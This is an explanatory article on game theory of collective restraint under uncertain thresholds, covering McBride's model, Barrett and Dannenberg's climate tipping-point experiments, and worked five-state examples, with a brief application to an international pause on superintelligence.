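# Collective restraint when the number of participants needed is uncertain

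## What does it mean that restraint needs enough participants?

Collective restraint means that several parties each give up a gain to reduce a danger they all share. Fishing nations do this when they leave part of a stock in the sea, and governments do it when they cut emissions. In many such cases, one party's sacrifice achieves nothing unless enough others hold back too. Whether parties hold back depends a good deal on whether they know how many participants are needed.

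In a simple example, five states can each develop a technology that would bring them wealth and power but could end in a catastrophe for all five. Each state either pauses or goes ahead. If at least three pause, there is no catastrophe; if fewer do, it happens. Pausing is the restraint, and three is the threshold, the smallest number of participants that averts the catastrophe. (A threshold can also be an amount, such as a total cut in emissions, in which case who supplies it does not affect the danger.) A state that pauses gives up 2 units of benefit, and avoiding the catastrophe is worth 10 units to every state, including those that did not pause. The five choose at the same time, and no court or treaty body can hold them to a promise.

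### Coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas

A state's best choice depends on how many of the other four pause. These are its payoffs in the three-of-five game:

| | 0 or 1 others pause | Exactly 2 others pause | 3 or 4 others pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| This state goes ahead | 0 | 0 | 10 |

*Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (McBride, 2010) reports laboratory games with groups of five and sometimes a threshold of three. It provides names for the columns. A pause is a lost cause in the left column, pivotal in the middle column, where it turns failure into success, and redundant in the right column.

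Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. One equilibrium here is that no state pauses, since a state that paused alone would lose 2 and gain nothing. Another is that exactly three states pause. Each of the three would fall from 8 to 0 by ending its pause, and each of the other two would fall from 10 to 8 by joining. No other number of pausing states is an equilibrium. A state pausing alone would gain by stopping, and if two pause, a third gains by joining them. If four or five pause, any one of them can stop and avoid the loss of 2.

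This is a coordination game because joint restraint and joint failure are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each state expects the others to do. A state should pause if it expects exactly two others to pause, and go ahead if it expects none to.

Now take the threshold away. Suppose that each pause still costs 2 but merely lowers the probability of the same catastrophe by ten percentage points. That makes it worth 1 to every state, the pausing state included:

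| | 0 others pause | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| This state goes ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Going ahead beats pausing by 1 in every column, so all five go ahead and get 0, when each could have had 3 if all had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by not contributing, though all would gain if all contributed. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* (Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches, 2023) gives a version with money. Ten players may each put a dollar into a pot, which grows fivefold, and all ten then share it equally. If everyone pays in, each player ends up 4 dollars ahead, but a player gets back only 50 cents from their own dollar.

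Both games allow free riding, which means enjoying the safety that others provide without contributing to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, nothing limits the number of free riders, and collective restraint fails. In the three-of-five game, at most two states can free ride, because a third would bring on the catastrophe it hoped the others would prevent.

A known threshold produces a coordination game only if a pause costs each state less than the resulting safety is worth to it. If the cost of a pause rose from 2 to 12, three pauses would cost 36 and bring the five states 50 in total, so the group would still gain. But safety is worth only 10 to each state, so none would pause, even if its own pause would be decisive, and failure would be the only equilibrium. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, finds the same divide in a model of climate treaties. When avoiding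 catastrophe is worth far more than it costs, countries need only coordinate, but when the margin is smaller, the only equilibrium is one in which catastrophe occurs.

### Joining, or leaving it to the others

In the three-of-five game, every state wants three states to pause, but each would rather be one of the two that go ahead. There are ten possible trios that could pause, and the payoffs don't favour any one of them.

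If the threshold rises to five, the quarrel disappears. A state that sees the other four pause then gets 8 by pausing and 0 by going ahead, so it has no reason to stay out. The economist Amartya Sen called this an assurance problem in 1967, in work on how much a society should save. Hammond (2008) explains in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* that a party in this situation does best to cooperate if all the others do, and otherwise does better not to. Sen contrasted it with the isolation paradox, his name for the prisoner's dilemma with many players.

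In a pure assurance game, each state wants to join as long as enough others do, however many that turns out to be, so it only needs confidence that they will. A threshold public good is a benefit that everyone enjoys once enough parties have contributed. When fewer than all are needed, a state wants to join only if exactly one more participant is required. It has no reason to join if too few others have joined or if enough already have. People who describe international agreements as "a coordination problem" often have the assurance game in mind, which is easier to solve.

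A treaty can turn a free-riding problem into a coordination problem. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that didn't join. If countries would lose more from the trade restrictions than they would gain by free riding, each wants to join, provided it expects the others to join too. In the five-state example, suppose that once three states pause, they impose a trade loss of 3 on each state that doesn't. A state that doesn't pause then gets 7 instead of 10, which is less than the 8 it would get by pausing, so either all five pause or none does.

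The problem also changes if states can restrain themselves by degrees, rather than only pausing fully or not at all. If averting the catastrophe takes 15 units of effort and each of five states supplies 3, every state is pivotal and none can safely cut back. Barrett's climate model has this form, and he looks mainly at equilibria in which all countries do the same. With divisible effort, states can argue over the size of their shares instead of over who gets to stay out. Equal shares are an obvious answer when the states are alike, but much less obvious when they differ.

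### Four kinds of doubt

So far we have assumed that the five states know everything in the payoff tables. They could be unsure in several ways, with different consequences.

Under threshold uncertainty, the states don't know how many of them must pause, but they know the possible numbers and the probability of each. The threshold might be two, three or four, for example, with equal probability. A further pause can then improve the odds of avoiding catastrophe without guaranteeing it. A wide enough range puts the states in the prisoner's dilemma above. If the threshold were equally likely to be any number from one to ten, each of the five states would lower the probability of catastrophe by exactly ten percentage points by pausing. The range from two to four is less damaging, because the effect depends on how likely a state's own pause is to be the one that reaches the threshold.

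Under ambiguity, the states know neither the threshold nor the odds of its possible values. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, created ambiguity in a laboratory by sending one student into another room to distribute 52 balls among 13 possible thresholds however they liked, without telling them why. A ball drawn at the end determined the threshold. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew the distribution during the game. Economists often reserve the word "risk" for known odds, and McBride concedes that it would be the stricter term for his own games, where players knew the odds. He uses "uncertainty" because earlier work did, and most of this literature uses it too.

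Impact uncertainty is doubt about how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose that escaping it is worth anything from 5 to 15, with an average of 10. A state that weighs outcomes by their probabilities will put 10 in its payoff table, the same value as before, so its choice doesn't change. Barrett and Dannenberg make this substitution in their model. It relies on the states expecting roughly the same average loss. A state that expects a loss of 1 will not give up 2 to prevent it, however sure it is of the threshold.

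Then there is doubt about what the others will do, and this survives even when the states know the threshold and the loss exactly. Imagine that the five cannot settle who the three will be, so that each pauses with the same probability, p. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, give the condition under which such a p, if above zero, is an equilibrium: the chance that exactly two of the other four pause must equal the cost of pausing divided by the benefit. For the five states that means

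6p²(1 − p)² = 2/10.

The better solution is p ≈ 0.76, at which the states avoid the catastrophe about 91 times in 100. If there are ten states and the threshold is still three, p falls to about 0.36 and the success rate to about 77 in 100. Nöldeke and Peña prove that, for any fixed threshold, the best equilibrium of this kind succeeds less often as the group grows. In all these cases, it is also an equilibrium for no state to pause.

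A state may also misjudge what the others would lose by pausing, how much they value safety or how far they care about anyone else. McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, cites separate theoretical work on each of these. Governments can reduce these doubts by talking, since each knows its own losses and intentions and may reveal them, but they cannot learn where a physical threshold lies this way. The doubts still add to one another, because a state that does not know how many pauses are needed will also find it harder to guess who else thinks a pause worthwhile.

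### Where the question came from

The theory began with goods such as a bridge, which a community gets in full or not at all. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, studied a game in which each person may make a fixed contribution and the good is provided if enough people do. They showed that contributions by exactly the efficient number of people form an equilibrium, whether or not contributors get their money back when the effort fails. But everyone in the game knew how many contributors were needed. Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, made the cost uncertain and found that people would often contribute too little in every equilibrium. For some distributions of the cost, even the slightest uncertainty had this effect. Most examples in this literature are domestic. McBride mentions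 residents who do not know how many requests it takes to get a traffic signal, and plotters who do not know how large a faction can overthrow a dictator.

Governments have faced this problem in climate negotiations. In the Framework Convention of 1992, they undertook to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but did not define what was dangerous. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 set a target of limiting warming to 2 degrees Celsius and let each country choose its own emissions cuts. Barrett and Dannenberg observe that the cuts countries offered were almost certain to miss the target. Barrett had asked whether fear of a catastrophic threshold could substitute for the enforcement that climate treaties lacked. He concluded that it could if countries knew where the threshold was, but normally not if they did not. In an experiment he ran with Dannenberg, most groups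 likewise avoided catastrophe when they knew the threshold and failed to when they did not.

Steel and colleagues object to applying that conclusion to present-day climate policy. The model behind it assumes that restraint always has a cost, which stays the same however many others join in. But solar power has become cheaper than fossil fuels in many places, partly because early adopters drove the price down for everyone else. They sketch a game in which ten players contribute a dollar each in turn, and every contribution earns all later players a rebate of 25 cents, so the fifth player pays nothing and those after that profit. The five-state tables also assume a fixed cost, since a pause subtracts 2 from the payoff in every column. That assumption might well fail in a technology race too, because falling behind hurts less when rivals have also slowed down.

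The five-state story assumes answers to two questions that are open to dispute for AI. The first is which states would have to join an agreement to hold off superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. In the story, the five states are interchangeable and any three are enough. Real states differ in their chips, companies and researchers, so the number of members may be a poor guide to whether the danger has passed. The second question is how much restraint the members would have to show. The story doesn't specify what a pause involves, but an actual agreement would have to specify what its members give up. It could, for instance, cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and its drafters would need to decide how low to set the cap and how long to keep it.

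## How does doubt about the number needed change the gain from joining?

In a 2006 article, McBride worked out how doubt about the threshold changes the chance that a state's own pause will decide the outcome. More doubt can reduce participation to zero, but he found that it can also increase participation.

### The rule for joining

McBride's model generalises the three-of-five game. There are n players, and success is worth v to each of them. Joining costs c, which is not refunded if the effort fails. The threshold is random, and all the players know the probability f(x) that it is exactly x. Each player wants the highest expected payoff, which is the average payoff across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

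A joiner pays c whether its contribution turns out to be a lost cause, redundant or pivotal, and gets v in return only when it is pivotal:

gain from joining = v × (probability of being pivotal) − c.

A player should therefore join if the probability of being pivotal is at least c/v, the ratio of cost to value. (McBride assumes that an indifferent player joins.) For a state that gives up 2 units for safety worth 10, the ratio is 0.2, so it should join if it has at least a one-in-five chance of making the difference. The overall chance of success does not enter the calculation. A state has the same reason to stay out whether it is almost sure the catastrophe will be avoided or almost sure it will happen, because its own pause is unlikely to matter in either case. Students in McBride's later experiment followed this rule only loosely, though they contributed more often when their reported beliefs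 made them more likely to be pivotal.

To find the equilibria, suppose that exactly C players join. Each joiner sees C − 1 others, so it is pivotal only if the threshold is exactly C, which has probability f(C). Each outsider sees C others and would be pivotal only if the threshold were C + 1. The joiners stay in and the outsiders stay out if

f(C) ≥ c/v and f(C + 1) < c/v.

Nobody joining is an equilibrium if f(1) is below c/v, and everybody joining is an equilibrium if f(n) is at least c/v. When the threshold is certain to be three, f(3) is 1 and f(4) is 0, so three players join whenever c is at most v, as in the three-of-five game.

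### Five states, three ranges

McBride illustrates the rule with five players and three states of knowledge. The threshold is either certain to be three, equally likely to be two, three or four, or equally likely to be any number from one to five. Its average is three in each case. If safety is still worth 10 to each state, his cost-to-value ratios of 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15 correspond to pauses that cost 4.5, 3 and 1.5. The table gives the largest number of states that pause in equilibrium:

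| Cost of a pause | Threshold is 3 | Threshold is 2, 3 or 4 | Threshold is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (c/v = 0.45) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (c/v = 0.3) | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.5 (c/v = 0.15) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose pausing lowers a state's payoff by 3 and the threshold is equally likely to be two, three or four. If four states are pausing and one withdraws, the remaining three will fall short if the threshold is four, which has a probability of one in three. The state that withdraws would save 3 but lose 3.33 on average, so it stays in. A fifth state stays out because it would certainly be redundant. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be any number from one to five, and all five states are pausing, a state that withdraws still saves 3 but raises the probability of catastrophe by only one in five. Its average loss is 2, so it leaves. The same calculation applies to every state,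 however many are pausing, so nobody pauses.

If the threshold is at least two, nobody pausing is still an equilibrium. But if it might be one, a state that pauses alone has a one-in-five chance of averting the catastrophe. That chance is worth 2 and pausing costs 1.5, so a state gains 0.5 by pausing, whatever the others do. The only equilibrium is then for all five states to pause, so the uncertainty has removed the coordination problem.

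More participation doesn't necessarily mean more safety. At a cost of 3, a fourth state pauses when the threshold changes from a known number to a range of two to four. Three pauses were certain to succeed when the threshold was known, so the fourth only covers the possibility that the threshold is four. The five states' total payoff falls from 41 to 38. When the range widens again, the effort collapses and the total drops to 0, although it would have been 35 if all five had paused.

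### Participation rises, then collapses

The example generalises easily as long as all the possible thresholds are equally likely. If there are m of them, each has probability 1/m, and joining can hold only while 1/m is at least c/v, or in other words while

m ≤ v/c.

Joint restraint therefore stops being an equilibrium when the number of possible thresholds exceeds v/c. If safety is worth 10, this limit is 2.2 possible thresholds when a pause costs 4.5, 3.3 when it costs 3, and 6.7 when it costs 1.5.

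Below the line, states join until their number reaches the top of the range. Each joiner within the range raises the chance of success by the same 1/m, so if joining is worth the cost to one state, it is worth it to the next. If the range extends beyond the size of the group, every state joins and they may still fall short. Above the line, the improvement isn't worth the cost to any state, and none joins. When every threshold in the range is equally likely, there is no equilibrium in which states join part of the way up the range and stop.

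More uncertainty can therefore raise participation. Widening the range around the same average raises its top, and the number of joiners rises with it, until the range is so wide that a pause is worth less to each state than it costs. Suppose there are 21 states, each values safety at 10, a pause costs 1.5, and the range is centred on eleven. If the threshold is certain, eleven states pause. If it lies between ten and twelve, twelve pause, and if it lies between nine and thirteen, thirteen do. If it lies between eight and fourteen, there are seven possible values, so a pause is worth only 10/7, or about 1.43, and no state pauses. With higher stakes, participation survives a wider range, but the stakes must be high for each state individually. If twenty thresholds are equally likely, every state that joins must value safety at no less than twenty times what it gives up.

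Pausing can benefit the group under far more doubt than individual states will accept. One more pause within the range is worth v/m to each of the n states, or nv/m in total, so the group gains from it as long as m is below nv/c. For five states with a pause costing 3, that limit is about 17 possible thresholds, but the states stop pausing at four. Between four and about 17, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

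By McBride's account, Nitzan and Romano had already found that contributions often rise when uncertainty is first introduced, and Suleiman had reached a similar result for equally likely thresholds in *Provision of step-level public goods under uncertainty* (1997). McBride then showed that the direction of the effect depends on how much success is worth relative to its cost.

The dividing line also moves if the players dislike risk. McBride notes that they worry more about joining a lost cause and less about being redundant, so the chance they require is no longer fixed at c/v but shrinks as more of the others join. Once everyone else has joined, a pause works like an insurance premium because it rules out the worst outcome. A cautious group may therefore hold together over a wider range than v/c, if it can form. It is hard to get anyone to pause while few others do, because a player whose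 sacrifice was wasted would suffer the catastrophe as well.

### When some thresholds are likelier than others

Assuming that the threshold is uniform, meaning equally likely to lie anywhere in its range, is partly a convenience. In *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, Barbieri and Malueg (2010) let players differ in how much they value success and still find very simple equilibrium strategies under this assumption. But people who are unsure of a number usually think some values are more likely than others. McBride's main theorems are about single-peaked distributions, in which the probability rises to one most likely value and then falls.

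Suppose that the threshold for our five states may still be anything from one to five, but with probabilities of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent. Participation then looks quite different from the case of equal odds:

| Cost of a pause | All five thresholds equally likely | Peak at three |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0 pause | 0 pause |
| 3 | 0 pause | 3 pause, 70% chance of success |
| 1.5 | 5 pause, certain success | 4 pause, 90% chance of success |

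The range is equally wide in both columns, so width alone no longer determines whether joining is worthwhile. The probability of the most likely number must exceed c/v. A few remote possibilities at either end do little harm if one number near the middle meets this condition.

With this uncertainty, there can also be an outcome between full success and collapse. When pausing costs 3, three states pause, which leaves a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. A fourth pause would cut this by 20 percentage points, which is worth 10 to the group but only 2 to the fourth state, less than its cost of 3. McBride proves that participation is too low in this sense whenever the next joiner's chance of being pivotal lies between c/(nv) and c/v. He also proves that a single-peaked distribution allows at most one equilibrium in which any states join, and that the number of joiners in it is never below the peak.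 Below the peak, each additional state is more likely to be pivotal than the one before, so there is no reason for joining to stop there.

His central result concerns two single-peaked distributions of the number needed, with the same average but different spreads, in a group large enough to be sure of success if everyone joins. The more spread-out distribution brings in at least as many joiners when c/v is low enough, but the narrower one does when c/v is high enough and it has the higher peak. This is because a wider spread moves probability from the peak to the tails. States with a low c/v are willing to join even in the upper tail, where each is now more likely to be pivotal, but states with a high c/v are willing to join only near the peak, where each is now less likely to be.

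When the probabilities have a single peak, extra doubt can make the group more likely to succeed as well as larger. Suppose a pause costs 1.5 and the thresholds from one to five have probabilities of 2, 12, 72, 12 and 2 percent. Three states pause, because a fourth would have only a 12 percent chance of being pivotal and needs 15 percent to join. The three succeed 86 percent of the time. If the probabilities spread to 4, 18, 56, 18 and 4 percent, the fourth state's chance of being pivotal rises to 18 percent, so it joins, and the success rate rises to 96 percent. The group's expected total rises from 38.5 to 42, even though it knows less about the threshold. The abstract of McBride's 2006 article describes the effect on both welfare and contributions as "not monotonic", meaning that it does not always run in the same direction.

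### If nothing settles who joins

Four of five states can pause in equilibrium only if something determines which state does not. Otherwise, each state might pause with the same probability p. McBride argues that equilibria of this second kind respond to uncertainty in broadly the same way as the first, and they do when the stakes are high. At a cost of 1.5, the average number of pausing states is about 4.0 if the threshold is known to be three, 4.3 if it lies between two and four, and 5 if it lies between one and five.

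But the increase at a cost of 3 disappears. With a threshold of two, three or four, a state can be pivotal only if one, two or three of the other four pause, and in each of those cases the threshold has a one-in-three chance of being the right number. Its probability of being pivotal is thus

(1/3) × [1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴],

which is never more than about 0.29, the value at p = 1/2. The state needs 0.3, so nobody pauses. With a known threshold of three, by contrast, each state would pause with a probability of about 0.66 and the group would succeed 78 times in 100. The same widening that took participation from three to four when the states could sort out their roles ends it when they can't. The optimistic half of McBride's result is therefore less robust than the table for the five states suggests. It holds without prior agreement on roles only if a pause is cheap enough.

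It also matters where the range of possible thresholds lies relative to the size of the group. Bolle (2014), in *On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games*, calculates success rates for six identical players who face a known threshold, when success is worth 2.8 times the cost of contributing. In the best equilibrium in which all players act alike, they succeed 71 percent of the time if one contributor is needed, 59 percent if two are, 85 percent if five are, and 100 percent if all six are. If three or four are needed, nobody contributes. When all six are needed, this is an assurance game, whereas when about half are needed, each player has little chance of being decisive.

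*The Difficulty of Easy Projects* (Dziuda, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2021) finds a related pattern when the cost of contributing varies from player to player. For standard cost distributions, valuable projects are more likely to succeed if they need more contributors. The opposite, which common sense suggests, holds only when extremely high costs are unusually frequent. So doubt about whether five or six of six states are needed may be much less damaging than doubt about whether three or four are.

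### States that are not alike

Nöldeke and Peña call the version with a known threshold and deliberately identical players a "stark model". Differences in cost or in the value of safety are easy to add to McBride's rule, because each state compares its chance of being pivotal with its own ratio of cost to the value of safety. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be two, three or four, and only three of the five states have ratios below one third. Those three can pause while the other two stay out, and the group then has a two in three chance of success. Even with equal odds, then, differences between states can produce the partial participation that identical states never settle on.

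The gain from joining changes more when some participants count for more than others towards the threshold. The Kyoto Protocol, which bound industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, needed ratification by 55 parties and by countries responsible for 55 percent of the industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Bolle notes that the parties reached the first figure easily, but without the United States they needed long negotiations and heavy concessions to Russia to reach the second, and the treaty came into force only in 2005.

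In the earlier example, the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to five, and each state gives up 3 by pausing. If one state counts double toward the threshold, its pause covers two possible thresholds instead of one. Its chance of being pivotal is then 40 percent, and pausing is worth 4 to it. It pauses alone, because pausing is worth only 2 to each of the others. The group escapes catastrophe two times in five, whereas it would never escape if all states had equal weight. But if the heavy state also gives up twice as much by pausing, it has no more reason to pause than the others and stays out too. A large state can therefore be expected to pause under doubt that deters small ones only if its sacrifice grows more slowly than its influence on the danger.

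Bolle calls players irreplaceable if no group can succeed without them. If such a player leaves its choice to chance, its expected payoff from joining must be zero. This is because it must be indifferent between joining and staying out, and staying out guarantees failure, which gives it nothing.

### States that disagree about the odds

McBride's players all assign the same odds to each possible threshold. Real governments may each be confident of a different threshold, and this can be worse than shared doubt. Suppose that a pause costs 3, that two of the five states are sure three pauses are enough, and that the other three are sure all five are needed. Each state knows what the others believe. If all five pause, the first two think they are redundant and leave. The other three then expect the effort to fail, so they leave too. If only three pause, at least one of them believes that five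 are needed and gives up. The only stable outcome is that no state pauses.

Suppose the states pool their opinions and agree on a 40 percent chance that three participants are needed and a 60 percent chance that five are. No state is confident any more, but full participation is an equilibrium, since a state that withdrew would save 3 and lose 6 on average. Three states pausing is also an equilibrium, because these odds have two peaks. Disagreement doesn't always prevent a pause. If three states had been convinced that three were enough, those three could have paused on their own, and the disagreement would have determined which states joined. They would have escaped the catastrophe only if they were right.

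States might also not know the odds that any given number of participants will be enough. *Sharing information and threshold ambiguity in public bads prevention* (Islam, Tanaka and Kotani, 2024) describes a model by Kishishita and Ozaki in which this kind of ambiguity lowers cooperation, which fits the laboratory results of Dannenberg and colleagues.

Giving everyone the same information does not always help either. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2024) studies players who are unsure whether success is worth having and receive private signals about it. In its simplest example, two people can work on a project that may or may not be valuable. If both work, they finish it. If only one works, that person finishes it with probability q. By working, a player with a good signal therefore raises the chance of completion by 1 − q if the other works, and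 by q if the other doesn't.

Suppose working costs half of what each player gains from a valuable project. Suppose also that the players' information becomes more alike, so that when one gets a good signal, the chance that the other does too rises from 40 to 80 percent. If q is 0.2, so that the project probably needs both players, a player's chance of making a difference rises from 0.44 to 0.68, and a player who would have shirked now works. If q is 0.8, the chance falls from 0.56 to 0.32, and a player who would have worked now shirks. Basak and colleagues prove a general version, in which more similar information increases participation when success takes many participants and can reduce it when a few are enough. They cite field evidence of both effects. Russian cities where people shared a social network saw more protest, while in an experiment in Hong Kong, learning that others planned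 to turn out made potential protesters more likely to stay at home.

*Contribution to a Public Good under Subjective Uncertainty* (Banerjee and Gravel, 2019) reaches a more encouraging result about agreement. In its model, contributors hold different beliefs about how much good their joint effort will do. Total effort rises if some of them become more optimistic. Under some further conditions on preferences, it also rises if those already contributing move closer to the average belief while that average stays the same. But the model has no threshold, and contributors can adjust their effort by any amount, so no one has to consider whether their own contribution will be decisive.

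## What if the doubt is about how much restraint is needed?

In McBride's model, a state either joins or stays out. Under many agreements, each party instead decides how much to do, such as how far to cut its emissions or its catch. The best-known model of this case comes from climate economics. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, used it to calculate how uncertain the threshold can be before full cooperation stops being a Nash equilibrium.

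### Cheap units and costly units

The model has N identical countries. Each can supply a limited number of cheap units of restraint at a cost of cA each, and a limited number of costly units at cB each. For the climate, the cheap units represent ordinary emissions cuts, and the costly ones represent using machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Every unit also gives every country a small benefit, b, by slowing gradual warming. If the total from all countries, Q, falls short of the threshold, each country loses X. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between a minimum, Qmin, and a maximum, Qmax, and all the countries' cheap units together add up to at most Qmin.

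Barrett and Dannenberg tested the model on groups of ten students, with poker chips as the units. Each player started with €11, enough to buy ten chips at €0.10 (cA) and ten more at €1 (cB). Every chip that anyone bought paid each player €0.05 (b), and a catastrophe cost each of them €15 (X).

Without the catastrophe, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip costs its buyer €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to them, but it brings the group €0.50. A costly chip also brings the group €0.50, which is less than its price, so even a group acting together would buy costly chips only to avert the catastrophe.

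Now suppose the threshold is known to be 150 chips. If each player buys ten cheap chips and five costly ones, they each spend €6, get back €7.50 and avoid the catastrophe. Holding back even one chip would trigger it, so a player who does so might as well hold back all fifteen. That player would save €6 but forfeit €0.75 and lose €15 to the catastrophe, so nobody gains by holding back. Everyone buying nothing is also an equilibrium, because no player can supply more than 20 of the 150 chips alone. The players are therefore in a coordination game. Their incentive to contribute when the others do is strong, because any loss above €5.25 would be enough to deter them from holding back.

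### The dividing line

When the threshold is uncertain, the group can rule out catastrophe only by supplying Qmax. Suppose that all countries are supplying equal shares of this total, and one of them considers withholding a costly unit. It would save the cost, cB, and give up the benefit, b. The total would drop one unit into the uncertain range, so the probability of catastrophe would rise from zero to 1/(Qmax − Qmin), and the country's expected loss would rise by X/(Qmax − Qmin). It keeps supplying the unit if

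X/(Qmax − Qmin) ≥ cB − b,

which is the same as

X ≥ (cB − b)(Qmax − Qmin).

Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only if the width of the range, Qmax − Qmin, is no more than X/(cB − b). This is the dividing line. It has the same form as McBride's limit of v/c possible thresholds, with the cost of a unit reduced by the small benefit that its supplier gets back. (If the range is very narrow, a country could also drop out altogether, as in the case of the known threshold, but a loss of €15 is more than enough to deter that.)

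In the chip game, the line lies at 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Withholding a costly chip always saves €0.95, but the effect on the expected loss depends on the width of the range:

| Threshold | Width | Added expected loss | Best total for the group | Highest equilibrium total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | €15.00 | 150 | 150 |
| 145–155 | 10 | €1.50 | 155 | 155 |
| 140–160 | 20 | €0.75 | 160 | 0 |
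| 135–165 | 30 | €0.50 | 165 | 0 |
| 100–200 | 100 | €0.15 | 200 | 0 |

Between the second row and the third, the average threshold stays at 150 and the group needs only five more chips to be safe, yet equilibrium contributions fall from 155 to nothing. As in McBride's model with equal odds, if contributing one costly chip isn't worthwhile, neither is contributing more.

Players stop buying the costly chips first. A cheap chip costs only €0.05 net, so when the total is within the range, it would be worth buying even if the range were 300 chips wide. But once nobody buys costly chips, the total is at most 100, which is no higher than the bottom of the range in any row. Buying a cheap chip then has no effect on the catastrophe, so players stop buying those too.

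The dividing line depends on the loss that each country bears itself, and its formula includes neither the average threshold nor the number of countries. If a catastrophe causes 150 units of damage worldwide, shared by ten equal countries, each loses 15 and the line stays at 15.8. If a hundred share it, each loses 1.5 and the line falls to about 1.6. For cooperation to survive the range from 100 to 200 in the chip game, the catastrophe would have to cost each player €95.

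### How much the group loses

When the range is 100 to 200, the only equilibrium is for nobody to buy any chips, which makes the catastrophe certain and costs each player €15. If all ten players bought all their chips, the catastrophe could not happen, and each would spend €11 and get €10 back, for a loss of €1.

Barrett worked through the first step in a 2012 lecture. If everyone is cooperating fully and one player withholds a costly chip, that player saves €1 but loses €0.05 in benefit and €0.15 in added expected loss, for a net gain of €0.80. Each of the other nine loses €0.20, so the group loses €1. A player who withholds all ten costly chips gains €8, while the others lose €2 each. If all ten players do this, only the 100 cheap chips are contributed, catastrophe is certain, and each player is €11 down. They then withhold the cheap chips too, and each ends €15 down.

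Barrett and Dannenberg give this a rough climate interpretation. Geological evidence suggests that the large polar ice sheets disappear between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. If losing them would be bad enough, countries would collectively do best to bring the concentration down to 350. But unless the loss to each country also meets the much stricter condition for the dividing line, the model predicts that they will let the concentration pass 550.

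Whether contributions collapse to zero depends on the form of the loss. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell analyse a game in which five players have 40 tokens each and lose 90 percent of whatever they have kept if the group misses the threshold. If the threshold may lie anywhere between 50 and 150, they calculate an equilibrium total of about 66 tokens, compared with 119 if the group acted as one. While catastrophe is likely, a kept token is worth little, so players lose little by contributing it. As the group gets safer, kept tokens become more valuable, and contributions stop. The result is milder than in the chip game, but 66 tokens still leave an 84 percent chance of catastrophe.

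### Doubt about the size of the loss

Under impact uncertainty, by contrast, players who care only about their average payoff treat an uncertain loss as if it were its expected value, as in the five-state example. Every condition above therefore still holds with that value in place of X.

Suppose the catastrophe in the chip game may cost anything from €10 to €20. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, withholding a costly chip adds between €1 and €2 to the expected loss. The average is €1.50, which is still more than the €0.95 saved. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, withholding the chip adds between €0.50 and €1, and the average of €0.75 is still less than the €0.95 saved. The dividing line between the two cases remains a threshold range 15.8 chips wide.

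Barrett and Dannenberg used this range of losses in their 2012 experiment, with a threshold of 150 in one version of the game. It was an easy case for the theory, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is nearly twice the €5.25 needed to keep players contributing. A harder test would include some losses too small to justify contributing.

The expected loss can also be too low to sustain cooperation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of AI language models playing a similar game, six players with 40 units each need to contribute 120 between them. If they miss the target, there is a probability p that they lose everything they have kept. A player who contributes a fair share of 20 keeps 20 for certain, and one who contributes nothing keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, so reaching the target is an equilibrium only if p is at least one half. Doubt about whether the catastrophe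 would do any harm can end cooperation, but only by lowering the expected loss.

Replacing X with its average is also valid only if the size of the loss is unrelated to the location of the threshold and players are neutral about risk. Cautious players would give extra weight to the worst losses, which should make them more willing to contribute.

Barrett adds that the average has to exist, and for some distributions with fat tails, in which extreme values remain fairly likely, it is infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman used such a distribution in his "dismal theorem" of 2009, in which the expected gain from cutting emissions has no limit under certain assumptions. Barrett points out that every country would then want to cut emissions as much as it could, whatever the others did, so countries would not need to coordinate. He avoids this result by assuming that countries value losses in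 proportion to their size.

### What a treaty can do when the threshold is known

Players in the chip game choose for themselves, without a treaty. Barrett's 2013 model adds a treaty. Countries first decide whether to sign. The signatories then choose their contributions together, and the other countries respond. A treaty is self-enforcing if no signatory wants to leave, no other country wants to join, and the signatories don't want to change its terms.

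Costs rise with effort in this model: a country that supplies q units pays cq²/2. In Barrett's main example there are 20 countries, b and c are both 1, and the threshold is 600, or 30 units each. Left to itself, each country would supply one unit. What a treaty can achieve depends on how much each country would lose in a catastrophe:

- If the loss is below 50, avoiding the catastrophe costs more than it is worth, even to the group.
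- If it is at least 420.5, avoiding it is an equilibrium, and a treaty with all 20 members can secure it.
- Between the two, the group would gain by avoiding it, but each country does better by cutting back to one unit while the others supply 30.

The middle region exists because restraint also reduces gradual warming. A country that stops contributing still gets that benefit from the others' restraint, which makes leaving more attractive. If averting the catastrophe were the only benefit, both limits would be 450, and coordination could avert any catastrophe worth averting.

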